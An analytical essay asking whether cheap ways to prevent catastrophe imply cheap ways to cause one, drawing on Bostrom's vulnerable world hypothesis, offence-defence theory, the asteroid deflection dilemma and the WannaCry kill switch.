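# Does a cheap way to prevent catastrophe imply a cheap way to cause one?

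## The question, and why protection and harm might cost the same

Sometimes one researcher or a small group notices a weakness that everyone else has missed, and a modest change removes much of a large risk. If so little effort can prevent a disaster, perhaps equally little could cause one. This possibility matters to people who work on computer security, infectious disease or advanced AI because it affects what they publish and which projects they take up.

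A tenant in a block of flats notices that the street door doesn't latch unless somebody pulls it hard. A new latch costs less than a lunch, takes an hour to fit, and keeps strangers out. Before it was fitted, a burglar could have entered by leaning on the door, so in this case a cheap way to prevent a burglary does imply a cheap way to commit one. A smoke alarm costs about the same and reduces the tenant's risk of dying in a fire, but that doesn't suggest that fires are easy to start.

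A small actor is an individual, a small team or a small organisation without the resources of a state or a large company. A step is cheap if such an actor has the money, time and skill to take it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a usable measure of "moderately easy", which is five semi-skilled people working for a year. High leverage means a large change in risk, up or down, for little money or effort. A protective intervention is a step meant to lower the chance or size of a catastrophe, and a route to catastrophe is the full series of steps by which somebody could cause mass harm. Catastrophe has no agreed threshold. Definitions range from harm to thousands of people to the crippling of civilisation, and a cheap method of causing the first may have no cheap version that causes the second.

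With those words in place, the second thought becomes an argument, which may be called the symmetry argument:

- Premise: a small actor has found a cheap step that greatly lowers the risk of a catastrophe.
- Premise: if one cheap step can lower a risk that far, another cheap step can raise it about as far.
- Conclusion: a small actor could cause a catastrophe about as cheaply.

The argument depends on the premise about raising and lowering, which is appealing because it fits physical intuition. If a pebble can steady a boulder balanced on a ridge, a light push can send it into either valley. Elementary calculus has a version of the same idea. Let *R*(*x*) be the risk when some setting of the system has the value *x*. If *R* varies smoothly, a small step *d* changes the risk by about *R*′(*x*) × *d*, and the opposite step changes it by about the same amount with the sign reversed. A small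 step has a large effect only where the slope is steep, so if a small step in one direction greatly lowers the risk, an equal step in the other direction greatly raises it.

Being able to raise a risk by as much as one can lower it does not mean being able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a cheap measure cuts a risk from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. An equal step in the opposite direction would raise it to 3 per cent, so a catastrophe would still be unlikely in any given year. The opposite step may also be unavailable. A house without smoke alarms, for example, has none to remove. Once an alarm is installed, somebody can take it down, but that only restores the earlier level of risk, unless the household has come to rely on the alarm and dropped its other precautions.

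A search for dangerous groups ran into this limit. The forum writer FJehn (2026) recounts in *Who shapes global risk?* that Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature in 2023 for groups with both the will and the means to destroy humanity directly, and found none. They did find groups willing and able to sabotage a measure against a global risk, but no such measure was under way.

### Three claims inside the argument

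The symmetry argument runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. The weakness just fixed was itself a cheap route to harm.
2. More weaknesses like it remain.
3. Somebody could turn the protection around and use it to do harm.

The tenant's broken latch gave a burglar a way in. Whether the cellar door has the same fault depends on who hung it and with what parts, so the tenant will have to check. The new latch is of little use to an attacker. If the landlord had instead installed an electronic lock controlled by telephone, an attacker with the right telephone could shut every tenant out or let anyone in.

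Whether a protection points to a way of doing harm depends largely on the kind of protection. A specific fix, such as a software patch, closes a known weakness, which may have offered a way to do harm. A general protection, such as backups or clean indoor air, works against many hazards without pointing to a particular weakness. Installing air filters doesn't teach a building manager how to start an outbreak. A reversible control is a protective device or power that would do harm if someone else held it or turned it off. The telephone-operated lock is one, and the worry that someone could misuse it would be just as serious if the old door had had no fault.

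Even a real weakness may be far from enough to cause a catastrophe. FJehn describes a model by Sandberg and Nelson (2020) of the stages a would-be bioterrorist must get through: having the insight, carrying it out and testing it, avoiding arrest, and reaching global scale. Each stage has its own difficulties, which are greater for people with few resources. In the model, weak malicious actors far outnumber powerful ones, but the powerful ones are more likely to get through every stage. Because the attacker must complete every indispensable stage, a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. A protection can therefore be cheap because it blocks a single stage that is easy to block, and in that case we can infer almost nothing from its price about the cost of the whole attack.

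People in computer security often describe the opposite asymmetry. Defenders must secure vast attack surfaces while attackers "need only succeed once", according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber operations from CNAS, a Washington think tank. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) surveys the debate and lists nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, including that attackers need one success, and nine for a defender's, including that attackers must penetrate all defences. These two arguments are compatible, because an attacker needs only one entrance out of many but then has to get past every barrier behind it. A fix is therefore strong evidence of a cheap way to cause harm when the weakness was in the last barrier, and weak evidence when several other barriers stood behind it.

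The argument's starting point is also in tension with the claim that many similar weaknesses remain. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses the example of a country building a wall along its border, though for a different purpose. A wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice a wall along half of it, because attackers can go through the gap. The last stretch of wall therefore lowers the risk a lot for its price, since it closes the only easy way in that was left. If the wall had fifty gaps, closing one would cost just as little but would hardly lower the risk, because attackers would use another. So the more weaknesses of the same kind remain, the less the fix can have achieved, at least against attackers who know where to look. Anyone who claims both that one repair removed most of the danger and that dozens of equally good openings remain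 needs to explain why attackers would not use them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A cheap way to cause catastrophe might exist even if nobody finds a cheap way to prevent one. Bostrom introduces this possibility by comparing invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn one.

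Bostrom's main example is an imagined history with "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have explained to colleagues why they should keep quiet without spreading the secret, and other physicists would have found it anyway. A ban on the materials would have had to cover glass and batteries everywhere. Some of the many people able to build a bomb would have done so, out of hatred, for extortion or to see what would happen. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed.

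The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. This means that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely: many people pursue money or status, but a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today. Devastation means an event at least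 as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, roughly 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

The hypothesis also covers wars between powerful states, the combined damage of millions of minor acts, and accidents. Bostrom calls the part that concerns small actors a Type-1 vulnerability, and whether a technology creates one depends on both how easy it is to use and how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people could make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count as vulnerable if the same team could, in the same year, make a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release. A technology therefore creates this kind of vulnerability only if it makes extreme harm possible with moderate effort, or moderate harm so easy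 that hundreds of people would each cause some.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question" but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it does little to support the symmetry argument, because in the "easy nukes" history causing harm takes almost no resources, while preventing it requires closing physics departments, confiscating glass and constant surveillance.

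Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that cheap ways to cause catastrophe are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a range. Nielsen first assumed that physics and the current state of technology determine where a world falls on that range, but came to think that accidents of history matter too. For instance, whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends on which microbes people's immune systems can already fight. To show how a world might be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, Nielsen imagines a planet with carbon dioxide for air and magnesium for sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think one impossible until they knew a good deal of chemistry. A little oxygen and an intense spark could then set the ground alight for as far as the sand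 reached. A society can also change its circumstances, by raising immunity or clearing away fuel, and this may close routes to catastrophe that nobody has found.

In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson questioned a belief then common in the technology world, that small groups are steadily gaining the power to do more damage. He had seen no data series showing this for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. The post quotes a 2018 remark by Anders Sandberg, who had compared the lethality of weapons per dollar and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. The forum post *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* adds that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable effect on biological attacks.

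I would not dismiss this evidence, but it has limits.

 

Records of attacks show what people did, which may be less than what they could have done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, also describes AI agents that can find previously unknown flaws in software, which they could not do when Hanson and Sandberg were writing. The missing trend is evidence against a steady rise in vulnerability, but it is weaker evidence against a single bad draw from the urn, which could happen without any sign in earlier data.

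### Attack, defence and what a finding gives away

Scholars of war have long studied the offence-defence balance, which compares how hard it is to attack with how hard it is to defend. The idea goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis in 1978, and the usual measure is a ratio of spending. If an attacker must invest $3 million to overcome a defender who has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1 in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise this by writing *F*(*A*, *D*) for the success that an attacker who invests *A* can expect against a defender who invests *D*. They find the smallest *A* that reaches a chosen level of success and divide *D* by it, so a larger result means an easier attack. The result can change as *D* grows, for example once a defender's wall spans the whole border, and it depends on who is fighting and what the attacker wants. For such reasons, Lohn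 doubts that defining a single balance for cyber conflict is feasible or even desirable.

In these terms, the symmetry argument holds only if the two costs are about equal, and nothing in the theory makes them so. An old rule of thumb for ground invasions puts the attacker's burden at three times the defender's. Lohn cites cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by six orders of magnitude. A defence can even lower the cost of attack without anyone seizing or disabling it. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* describes an imaginary country that builds impenetrable walls on its borders. One neighbour has a stock of germ weapons and had held back only for fear that the disease would return across the border. The walls remove that fear. Real tools can help both sides more directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that software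 which finds flaws for defenders to repair may also find them for attackers to exploit.

Knowledge can also change how much effort protection and harm take. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon, or a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out. Drawing attention to information can also be hazardous, even if every fact is already in print. An adversary must search among countless possible ways of doing harm, so a public discussion that singles out the most potent can save a lot of work. Bostrom argues that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A notice in the hallway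 about the faulty latch would help the tenants, but it would also help a burglar until somebody fitted the new one, whereas a notice about smoke alarms would not help a burglar.

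## Asteroid deflection, an early form of the argument

A spacecraft that can nudge an asteroid off a collision course with Earth might also be able to nudge a harmless one onto such a course. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the planetary scientist Steven Ostro made this argument in 1994. Neither use is cheap, because both require powerful rockets, precise tracking and, in the version Sagan and Ostro discussed, nuclear bombs, so no small actor could manage either. The example therefore helps answer whether a protection can be used to cause harm, but not whether doing so would be cheap.

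The idea is older than Sagan and Ostro. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for charitable donors, credits it to the American aerospace writer Dandridge Cole. In January 1962 Cole warned that the Soviet Union might be able to steer an asteroid at a target on Earth as early as 1970, and he and Donald Cox set out the idea in their 1964 book *Islands in Space*. Cold War writers sometimes called this threat "Ivan's Hammer", and people now call the general problem the deflection dilemma.

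### A push in either direction

The argument starts from the natural danger of asteroid impacts. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide. It would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people, mostly through hunger and disease. Such an impact happens once in a few hundred thousand years on average, so the chance of one in the next century is about one in a few thousand. If one impact in 500,000 years kills 1.5 billion people, the average is 3,000 deaths a year, a thousandth of the deaths from smoking at the time.

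Astronomers had already proposed Spaceguard, a six-telescope search for asteroids at least a kilometre across. Its planners expected to find more than 95 per cent of them within 30 years for $300 million. Sagan and Ostro thought the plan reasonable but worried about the next step, developing the means to move an asteroid.

The most widely discussed method was to explode nuclear bombs close to the asteroid's surface. Because one large blast might break the asteroid up, they thought the only prudent approach was to "herd" it with several smaller blasts, of 20 megatons or less, and to measure its path after each. The same procedure could steer a harmless asteroid towards Earth. Their example was the asteroid 1991 OA. With Alan Harris of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Greg Canavan of Los Alamos, they calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could put it on course to hit Earth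 in 2070. The largest bomb ever tested yielded about 50 megatons. They conceded that steering an asteroid towards Earth is harder than steering one away, but not by orders of magnitude.

An attacker would also need a suitable asteroid. Astronomers then knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids at least a kilometre across, and Sagan and Ostro estimated that about one of these a century would pass close enough for somebody to divert it into the Earth. They estimated that there were about 2,000 in total. At the same rate per asteroid, a complete catalogue would offer about twenty such passes a century, or one every five years.

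Online discussions of the dilemma repeat another figure, about 100 opportunities for misuse for every opportunity to defend the Earth. It comes from *The Deflection Dilemma*, a 1994 book chapter by Harris, Canavan, Sagan and Ostro, and applies to a system that can change an asteroid's speed by about one metre per second. Simple geometry gives a ratio of that size. A circle ten times as wide as the Earth has 100 times the area, so roughly 100 asteroids pass through it for each one that hits, and anyone able to shift an asteroid by ten Earth radii has about that many to aim at the Earth. The ratio rises steeply with the strength of the system. If there were twenty usable passes a century and one catastrophic natural impact in thousands of centuries, the ratio would be tens of thousands to one.

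These ratios count opportunities for misuse, which do no damage unless somebody able to use them wants to. According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, Sagan put the odds of needing to deflect a natural asteroid in any 50-year period at about 1 in 10,000 and thought misuse almost certainly more likely. As historical evidence, Sagan and Ostro pointed to Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive, and to the fact that madmen sometimes come to lead modern states. If a natural catastrophe happens once in 500,000 years, a deflection system makes the world safer only if it adds less than about a 1-in-500,000 chance per year of an equally bad deliberate or accidental impact. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the historical examples can't settle whether the true figure is below that threshold, and nobody can confidently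 say that it is.

### Survey now, build later

Sagan and Ostro concluded that the world should start looking for dangerous asteroids immediately but develop the means to deflect them only when it found one on a collision course. A survey would probably give decades or even centuries of warning, so waiting to develop deflection would hardly reduce safety, and later technology would probably be cheaper and safer. Building early would make misuse possible long before there was anything to defend against. Brooks (1997), writing on space law, likewise recommended a larger detection network and caution about deflection.

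NASA formally began the survey in 1998, aiming to find 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized asteroids within ten years. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison 2005) reports that NASA spent about $3 million a year, with help from volunteers and US Air Force telescopes. Over the decade, that comes to about a tenth of the original estimate. *Impact Deflection of Potentially Hazardous Asteroids Using Current Launch Vehicles* (Koenig and Chyba 2007) reports that by November 2006 astronomers had found about 85 per cent of the estimated 1,000 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across. None of the asteroids known when Morrison wrote threatened to hit the Earth in the next several centuries.

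The asteroid survey gave a lot of protection for little money, and there was no equally cheap way to do the opposite. The telescopes showed that most of the feared collisions were not coming and gave people time to act if one was, all without moving an asteroid. Erasing the catalogue would take away that knowledge without bringing an asteroid any closer. The catalogue could still be misused, because it lists asteroids that someone might redirect toward the Earth. Sagan and Ostro wrote that with nearly every large asteroid on record, finding one, changing its orbit and crashing it into the Earth might take no more than a few years. But nobody could use the list this way without rockets, and every observatory could notice a changed orbit by comparing it with the path the catalogue predicts.

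A completed survey also weakens the case for building a deflection system in advance. Morrison estimated that the last undiscovered tenth of kilometre-sized asteroids had an expected toll of roughly 100 deaths a year, compared with Sagan and Ostro's estimate of 3,000 for the whole hazard. A standing system would therefore remove less natural risk but carry the same risk of misuse.

How safe it is to wait depends on how much time a deflection needs. In a real mission the push would usually speed the asteroid up or slow it down slightly, which changes the length of its orbit around the Sun. It then arrives a little earlier or later on each circuit, and the difference accumulates. For a nearly circular orbit, an equation that Koenig and Chyba derive reduces to

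Δ*v* = *d* / (3*t*)

where Δ*v* is the change in speed, *d* the distance by which the asteroid must end up displaced and *t* the time left before the collision. To shift an asteroid by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometres, takes some 3 millimetres per second with 20 years to go and 13 with five. By their calculations, a single heavy rocket carrying an inert weight could deflect 93 per cent of 500-metre asteroids on 20 years' notice. For a kilometre-sized rocky asteroid, ten launches would cover 94 per cent of cases on 20 years' notice, and two launches would do the same on a century's.

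These results support waiting when the warning is long, but it may be short. *The Deflector Selector* (2018) notes that a technology is useless if it takes longer to develop than the asteroid takes to arrive. Long-period comets are the hardest case, because they may give only months of warning. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, but judged a defence against the long-period ones too expensive and too dangerous to build. Morrison, Harris and colleagues (2003), in *Dealing with the Impact Hazard*, add that even an asteroid's threat may be confirmed late. Early observations leave a wide range of possible paths, most apparent threats vanish as the range narrows, and governments will be tempted to wait until they know whether the asteroid will hit. As a compromise, Morrison and colleagues describe building and testing a fairly cheap general-purpose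 interceptor, then shelving it until an emergency requires mass production. That would shorten the delay without keeping a fleet ready to launch, although people would still know how to build the interceptors.

### How much harder is it to hit the Earth than to miss it?

Founders Pledge accepts that deflection technology can be used for attack as well as defense, but thinks Sagan overstated the danger. One of its objections is that a defender can send the asteroid almost anywhere except the Earth, while an attacker has to send it to one small place, so a tool accurate enough for defense may be far too crude for attack.

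An attacker needs much more precision than a defender. A defender who needs to shift an asteroid by one Earth radius does no harm by shifting it fifty. An attacker whose chosen asteroid would pass ten radii from the Earth's centre must shift it by ten radii to within about one, a margin of 10 per cent. At a hundred radii the margin falls to about 1 per cent. (The Earth's gravity widens the target somewhat.) The attacker must also push harder. For the same asteroid and the same lead time, a shift of a hundred radii takes a hundred times the push that a shift of one does, which qualifies Sagan and Ostro's claim about orders of magnitude.

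The asymmetry is real but not decisive, because an attacker can choose the asteroid. An attacker could wait for one that was easy to move and already due to pass close by, whereas a defender has to deal with whatever is coming, perhaps a large asteroid discovered late. Repeated small pushes, with a measurement after each, would also correct much of the aiming error, though they would require more launches. A military planner would want to hit a particular country, but somebody who wanted a global catastrophe could let a large enough asteroid fall anywhere, since its dust would spread around the world.

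Another objection is that an asteroid is a slow and conspicuous weapon. Founders Pledge quotes a 2002 RAND study, which found that even the smaller asteroids suited to military use would take months to arrive after the decision to use them. By then the war might be over. The delay gives a state with ordinary war aims a strong reason to choose another weapon, but it would matter less to somebody who wanted destruction for its own sake and had no demands to negotiate. As for secrecy, Sagan and Ostro had asked whether anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away, and whether an attacker could hide them behind the asteroid. A good asteroid catalogue makes concealment harder only if observers keep checking it and share what they find.

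Founders Pledge also argues that a defender could push the asteroid off course again. The defender would again have the easier target, since the asteroid only has to miss Earth. But someone other than the attacker would need a working deflection system, and Sagan and Ostro advised against building one until a threat appeared. An attacker who had prepared in secret might leave others too little time to build one from scratch. The argument is strongest if several rival powers have the technology, an arrangement that Sagan and Ostro considered and called "wildly unrealistic".

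Finally, anyone who could redirect a large asteroid could obtain other weapons of mass destruction more cheaply. The RAND study suggested that asteroid weapons might be of only academic interest to countries with nuclear arsenals. Founders Pledge expects that biological weapons would be simpler and much cheaper for a group that wanted to kill nearly everyone. Sagan and Ostro offered one exception, a regime with only a few nuclear bombs, because they knew of no other way for so few to destroy civilisation. Such a regime would still need to guide spacecraft to an asteroid and steer it over a long period. The existence of cheaper weapons therefore makes misuse of asteroid deflection unlikely, but those weapons pose a larger risk themselves, and the deflection technology is no less reversible.

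The technology has also spread more slowly than Sagan and Ostro thought it might. They wrote that within a few decades many nations might be able to track kilometre-sized asteroids precisely and reach them unobtrusively. More than twenty years later, the Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense* still described only a small group of nations as having the expertise and resources to protect the planet.

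### What DART changed

In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one called Didymos. According to ESA's *The Incredible Adventures of the Hera mission*, the collision made Dimorphos the first object in the Solar System whose orbit humans had shifted. DART carried no bomb, and a defence that works by collision avoids the standing force of nuclear-armed rockets that Sagan and Ostro feared, although they held that their argument also applied to non-nuclear methods. The test also departed from their advice, because NASA tried deflection when no known asteroid threatened Earth. Still, a single demonstration is much closer to a prototype kept in storage than to a fleet kept ready for launch.

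Follow-up missions may help attackers as well as defenders. When a spacecraft hits an asteroid, debris thrown out of the crater gives the asteroid an extra push, and Koenig and Chyba found that the size of this push was the greatest source of uncertainty in their simulations. With a century's notice, one or two launches would deflect most kilometre-sized rocky asteroids if debris added to the push, but ten to thirty would be needed if it did not. A defender can allow for this uncertainty by sending extra spacecraft, whereas an attacker who misjudges the push will probably miss. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has reached the asteroid Didymos to study it and its moon Dimorphos, and ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face* (2026) reports that the DART impact flattened one side of Dimorphos into a crater. Better measurements should make deflection cheaper and more reliable,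 but they should also reduce the aiming error that protects the Earth from misuse.

Deflection can do harm even when nobody intends it. A push that is too weak may only move the point of impact from one country to another that the asteroid would otherwise have missed. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) treats this as a more pertinent problem than deliberate misuse. Whoever controlled the mission would have to decide which people to put at risk.

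Sabotage is the closest a small actor comes to being able to cause an impact. Founders Pledge imagines a doomsday cult that hacks into a deflection mission and disables it, so that an asteroid already headed for the Earth stays on course. That would take far fewer resources than moving an asteroid, and the hackers wouldn't need to aim anything. But it would require an asteroid on a collision course, which is rare. Hijacking a test mission to steer a harmless asteroid into the Earth would remove that requirement, but the spacecraft would have to be capable of far more precise work than its builders designed it to do.

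## The $10.69 web address that stopped the WannaCry worm

In May 2017, Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old researcher in an English seaside town, stopped a worldwide computer attack by registering an unused web address for about eleven dollars. Unlike moving an asteroid, this was within a small actor's means. The attack, WannaCry, was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anybody opening anything. It carried ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. By the next morning, other people were trying to knock Hutchins's web address offline.

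### Friday 12 May

The worm spread through a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency had developed a tool to exploit the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, according to Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world*, the Shadow Brokers published a large cache of hacking tools. Anyone could then attack computers without the patch.

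WannaCry began spreading at about nine in the morning, British time. English hospitals reported trouble before lunch, and NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) puts the worldwide total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and some other services. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but had problems, often because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 GP practices. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, though no organisation reported harm to patients.

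Hutchins was on holiday that week. Writing as MalwareTech (2017), in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, he described coming home from lunch at about 2.30, seeing the reports from hospitals, getting a copy of the worm from a fellow researcher and running it on a test machine. It tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered it. He did this routinely in his job tracking networks of infected computers for a security company, Kryptos Logic, because taking over the addresses those computers contact is a good way to count them and warn the victims. He had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year.

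Hutchins didn't know that the worm checked this address before running and stopped if it got an answer. He spent the next few hours keeping his overloaded servers running and mapping the infections. At about half past six, a colleague read the code and told him that the registration had set the ransomware off, which caused some panic. Another researcher had just posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. He then cut his test machine off from the address, ran the worm once more, and watched it lock his files, which showed him that he had stopped the attack.

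### What eleven dollars bought

The price of the web address is usually given as $10.69. A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral gives £8.50, and a former US federal security chief testified to the House Science Committee that it was under $11.

The number of infections the address prevented is harder to estimate. Kryptos Logic could log each attempt because each one contacted its servers. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that there had been about a million in the first two days. After two weeks, Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimated 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported* said that the count had passed 60 million by mid-June, which Kryptos Logic's chief executive, Salim Neino, thought might mean 10 to 15 million separate systems. By December the count had reached about 900 million, according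 to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry: End of Year Retrospective* (2017).

The larger figures count attempted infections, and one computer can make many attempts. *3 Lessons Agencies Need to Learn from WannaCry* (Nextgov, 2017) reports that the worm tried to infect a single American hospital about 275,000 times on 8 and 9 June. Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm reached 2 to 3 million separate machines in the first two weeks without locking their files. It had locked a few hundred thousand before the address went live. All these figures come from the company that owned the address, and nobody else had the same data.

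Estimates of the damage are rougher still. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts the cost to the NHS at £92 million: £19 million in lost patient care and £73 million in IT work, nearly all of it during the clean-up. The department had collected no systematic data and called the figures approximate. A case history from Connecticut College puts the worldwide damage at $4 billion to $8 billion. Kryptos Logic also estimated billions, and thought the damage could easily have reached tens of billions if no one had registered the address.

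That last figure depends on how long the address would otherwise have stayed unregistered, which is probably not long, because security researchers routinely look for such addresses. Grooten (2017) writes in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* that someone was bound to register this one and Hutchins was merely first. Hutchins therefore personally prevented only the harm WannaCry would have done before the next researcher registered the address, though that could still have been a lot. TechCrunch describes the worm as able to infect thousands of computers a minute. At two thousand a minute, a three-hour delay would have meant another 360,000 infected computers.

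The $10.69 price also leaves out most of the cost of finding the address. Hutchins had servers ready to receive the traffic and colleagues who sent him samples, and he regularly bought addresses, most of which turned out to be less important. Three thousand of them at $10.69 each would come to about $32,000.

### Why the fix was cheap

Hutchins's discovery revealed no new way to do harm. The weakness he found was in the worm, and nobody could have used it to attack a hospital. The attackers were already using the flaw in Windows, which Microsoft had patched two months before the outbreak.

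We also can't infer what the attack cost from the price of the address. Registering the address blocked only one stage of the attack, and it would have cost $10.69 whether WannaCry's makers spent ten thousand dollars or ten million on the rest.

Stopping the worm was cheap because the attackers had made a mistake. Nobody has established why they included the check. Hutchins came to think it was a badly planned attempt to detect researchers' test machines, some of which answer on behalf of any address a program tries to contact. Others thought it was a deliberate off switch in case the worm got out of control. Grooten finds neither explanation satisfactory, because it was common knowledge that somebody would quickly register the address, and there were much better ways to do either job. The former security chief told the House committee, "We were lucky," and said that most malicious programs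 "aren't so easy to stop."

Any similar weaknesses that remain in other worms would help defenders, because each careless check would give them another cheap way to stop an attack, whereas more broken latches in a building would be bad for its tenants.

In May 2017, the leak and the outbreak, rather than the low price of the web address, were evidence that causing serious harm now took few resources. Two weeks after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic warned that a single individual using publicly known tools could do as much damage as a state. WannaCry is an imperfect example, since the American and British governments both blamed North Korea. A better example, from the company's December review, is Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras, video recorders and routers that had knocked major websites offline in 2016. People had suspected a state was behind it, but its origins turned out to be "far more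 pedestrian".

### The attacks on the address

When Hutchins registered the address, he also created a new way to help WannaCry, because anyone who took the address offline would let the worm run again. The address had become a reversible control, as an off switch in an AI chip would be, although nobody had planned it.

Networks built with the Mirai software began flooding the address with junk traffic almost as soon as the news broke. TechCrunch reports that the first attack started at about eight on Saturday morning. The attacks came almost daily and within about a week had peaked at 20 gigabits per second, according to HackRead's *Hackers trying to bring back WannaCry attacks by DDoSing its KillSwitch*, which cites Wired. In the Wired text reproduced by MacSurfer, Hutchins says he doubted that WannaCry's creators were responsible, and thought other hackers wanted to restart the worm because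 they would enjoy watching it spread. He told Bloomberg that most of the attackers were low-level and semi-skilled. Bostrom's argument about human motives predicts that such people exist, although these attackers wanted to do far less harm than destroying civilisation.

Somebody also tried to take over the address. IBTimes UK's *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch* reported that on 14 May Hutchins posted an email that appeared to show an attempt from China to steal it. Nobody knows the motive, but a researcher at the security company Kaspersky suggested that the person might only have wanted to count the victims.

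People who meant well did more damage than either. *Pulling the plug on huge hacking* (Leovy, 2017) describes how French authorities shut down two of Kryptos Logic's servers, apparently believing that the servers were spreading the worm. Kryptos Logic thought some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the address for a time, which would have exposed the machines they wanted to protect. Two years later, the internet company Cloudflare was still receiving a handful of requests a year to take the address down.

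Keeping the address online took far more than the $10.69 spent to register it. Hutchins's colleague Jamie Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days. Their rented Amazon servers scaled up automatically to absorb the floods of traffic. Just after midnight on 16 May, the pair handed protection of the address to Cloudflare, which provided it for free. According to TechCrunch, the address did not go down once in its first two years. A small actor had bought the protection, but it survived its first week partly because some very large companies were willing to help.

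So the address was a single point of failure, but attackers could not easily take it offline. One address is also much easier to guard than hundreds of thousands of neglected computers, because defenders can concentrate their efforts on it. Losing it would not have revived the whole outbreak at once either. A Cisco security researcher told Wired that infected machines would have resumed spreading the worm only as their owners restarted them.

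Still, the possible harm from losing the address did not simply shrink over time. Computers kept catching the worm, and with no locked files to alert them, the people in charge had little reason to act. According to Leovy, Neino testified that the would-be victims included major American hospitals whose leaders might still not know. Hankins told TechCrunch that the address prevented about 60 million activations of the ransomware in June 2019 alone.

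### Why the address was not enough

On 13 May, the day after the outbreak, Hutchins warned that the registration stopped only this version of the worm, and that the attackers could remove the check and try again. New versions appeared over the weekend. Some just checked a different address, and researchers registered those too. Check Point Research registered one on 15 May and then received about one connection a second, according to its *WannaCry* (2017). Kryptos Logic suspected that someone with only basic skills had made the changes, and wondered why that person had kept a check at all.

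Other versions ignored the check. In the last three months of 2018 the security company Sophos blocked about 5.1 million WannaCry infections on its customers' machines, and Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, found 12,481 versions among them. The original turned up only 40 times. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the versions, which accounted for nearly 98 per cent of the detections. Every one bypassed the address, but the part that locks files was also broken in all of them, so they spread without holding anyone to ransom. Researchers had seen the most common of them on 14 May 2017, so within two days of the start of the outbreak somebody had made a version that Hutchins's address could not stop. It did little harm only because it could not lock files.

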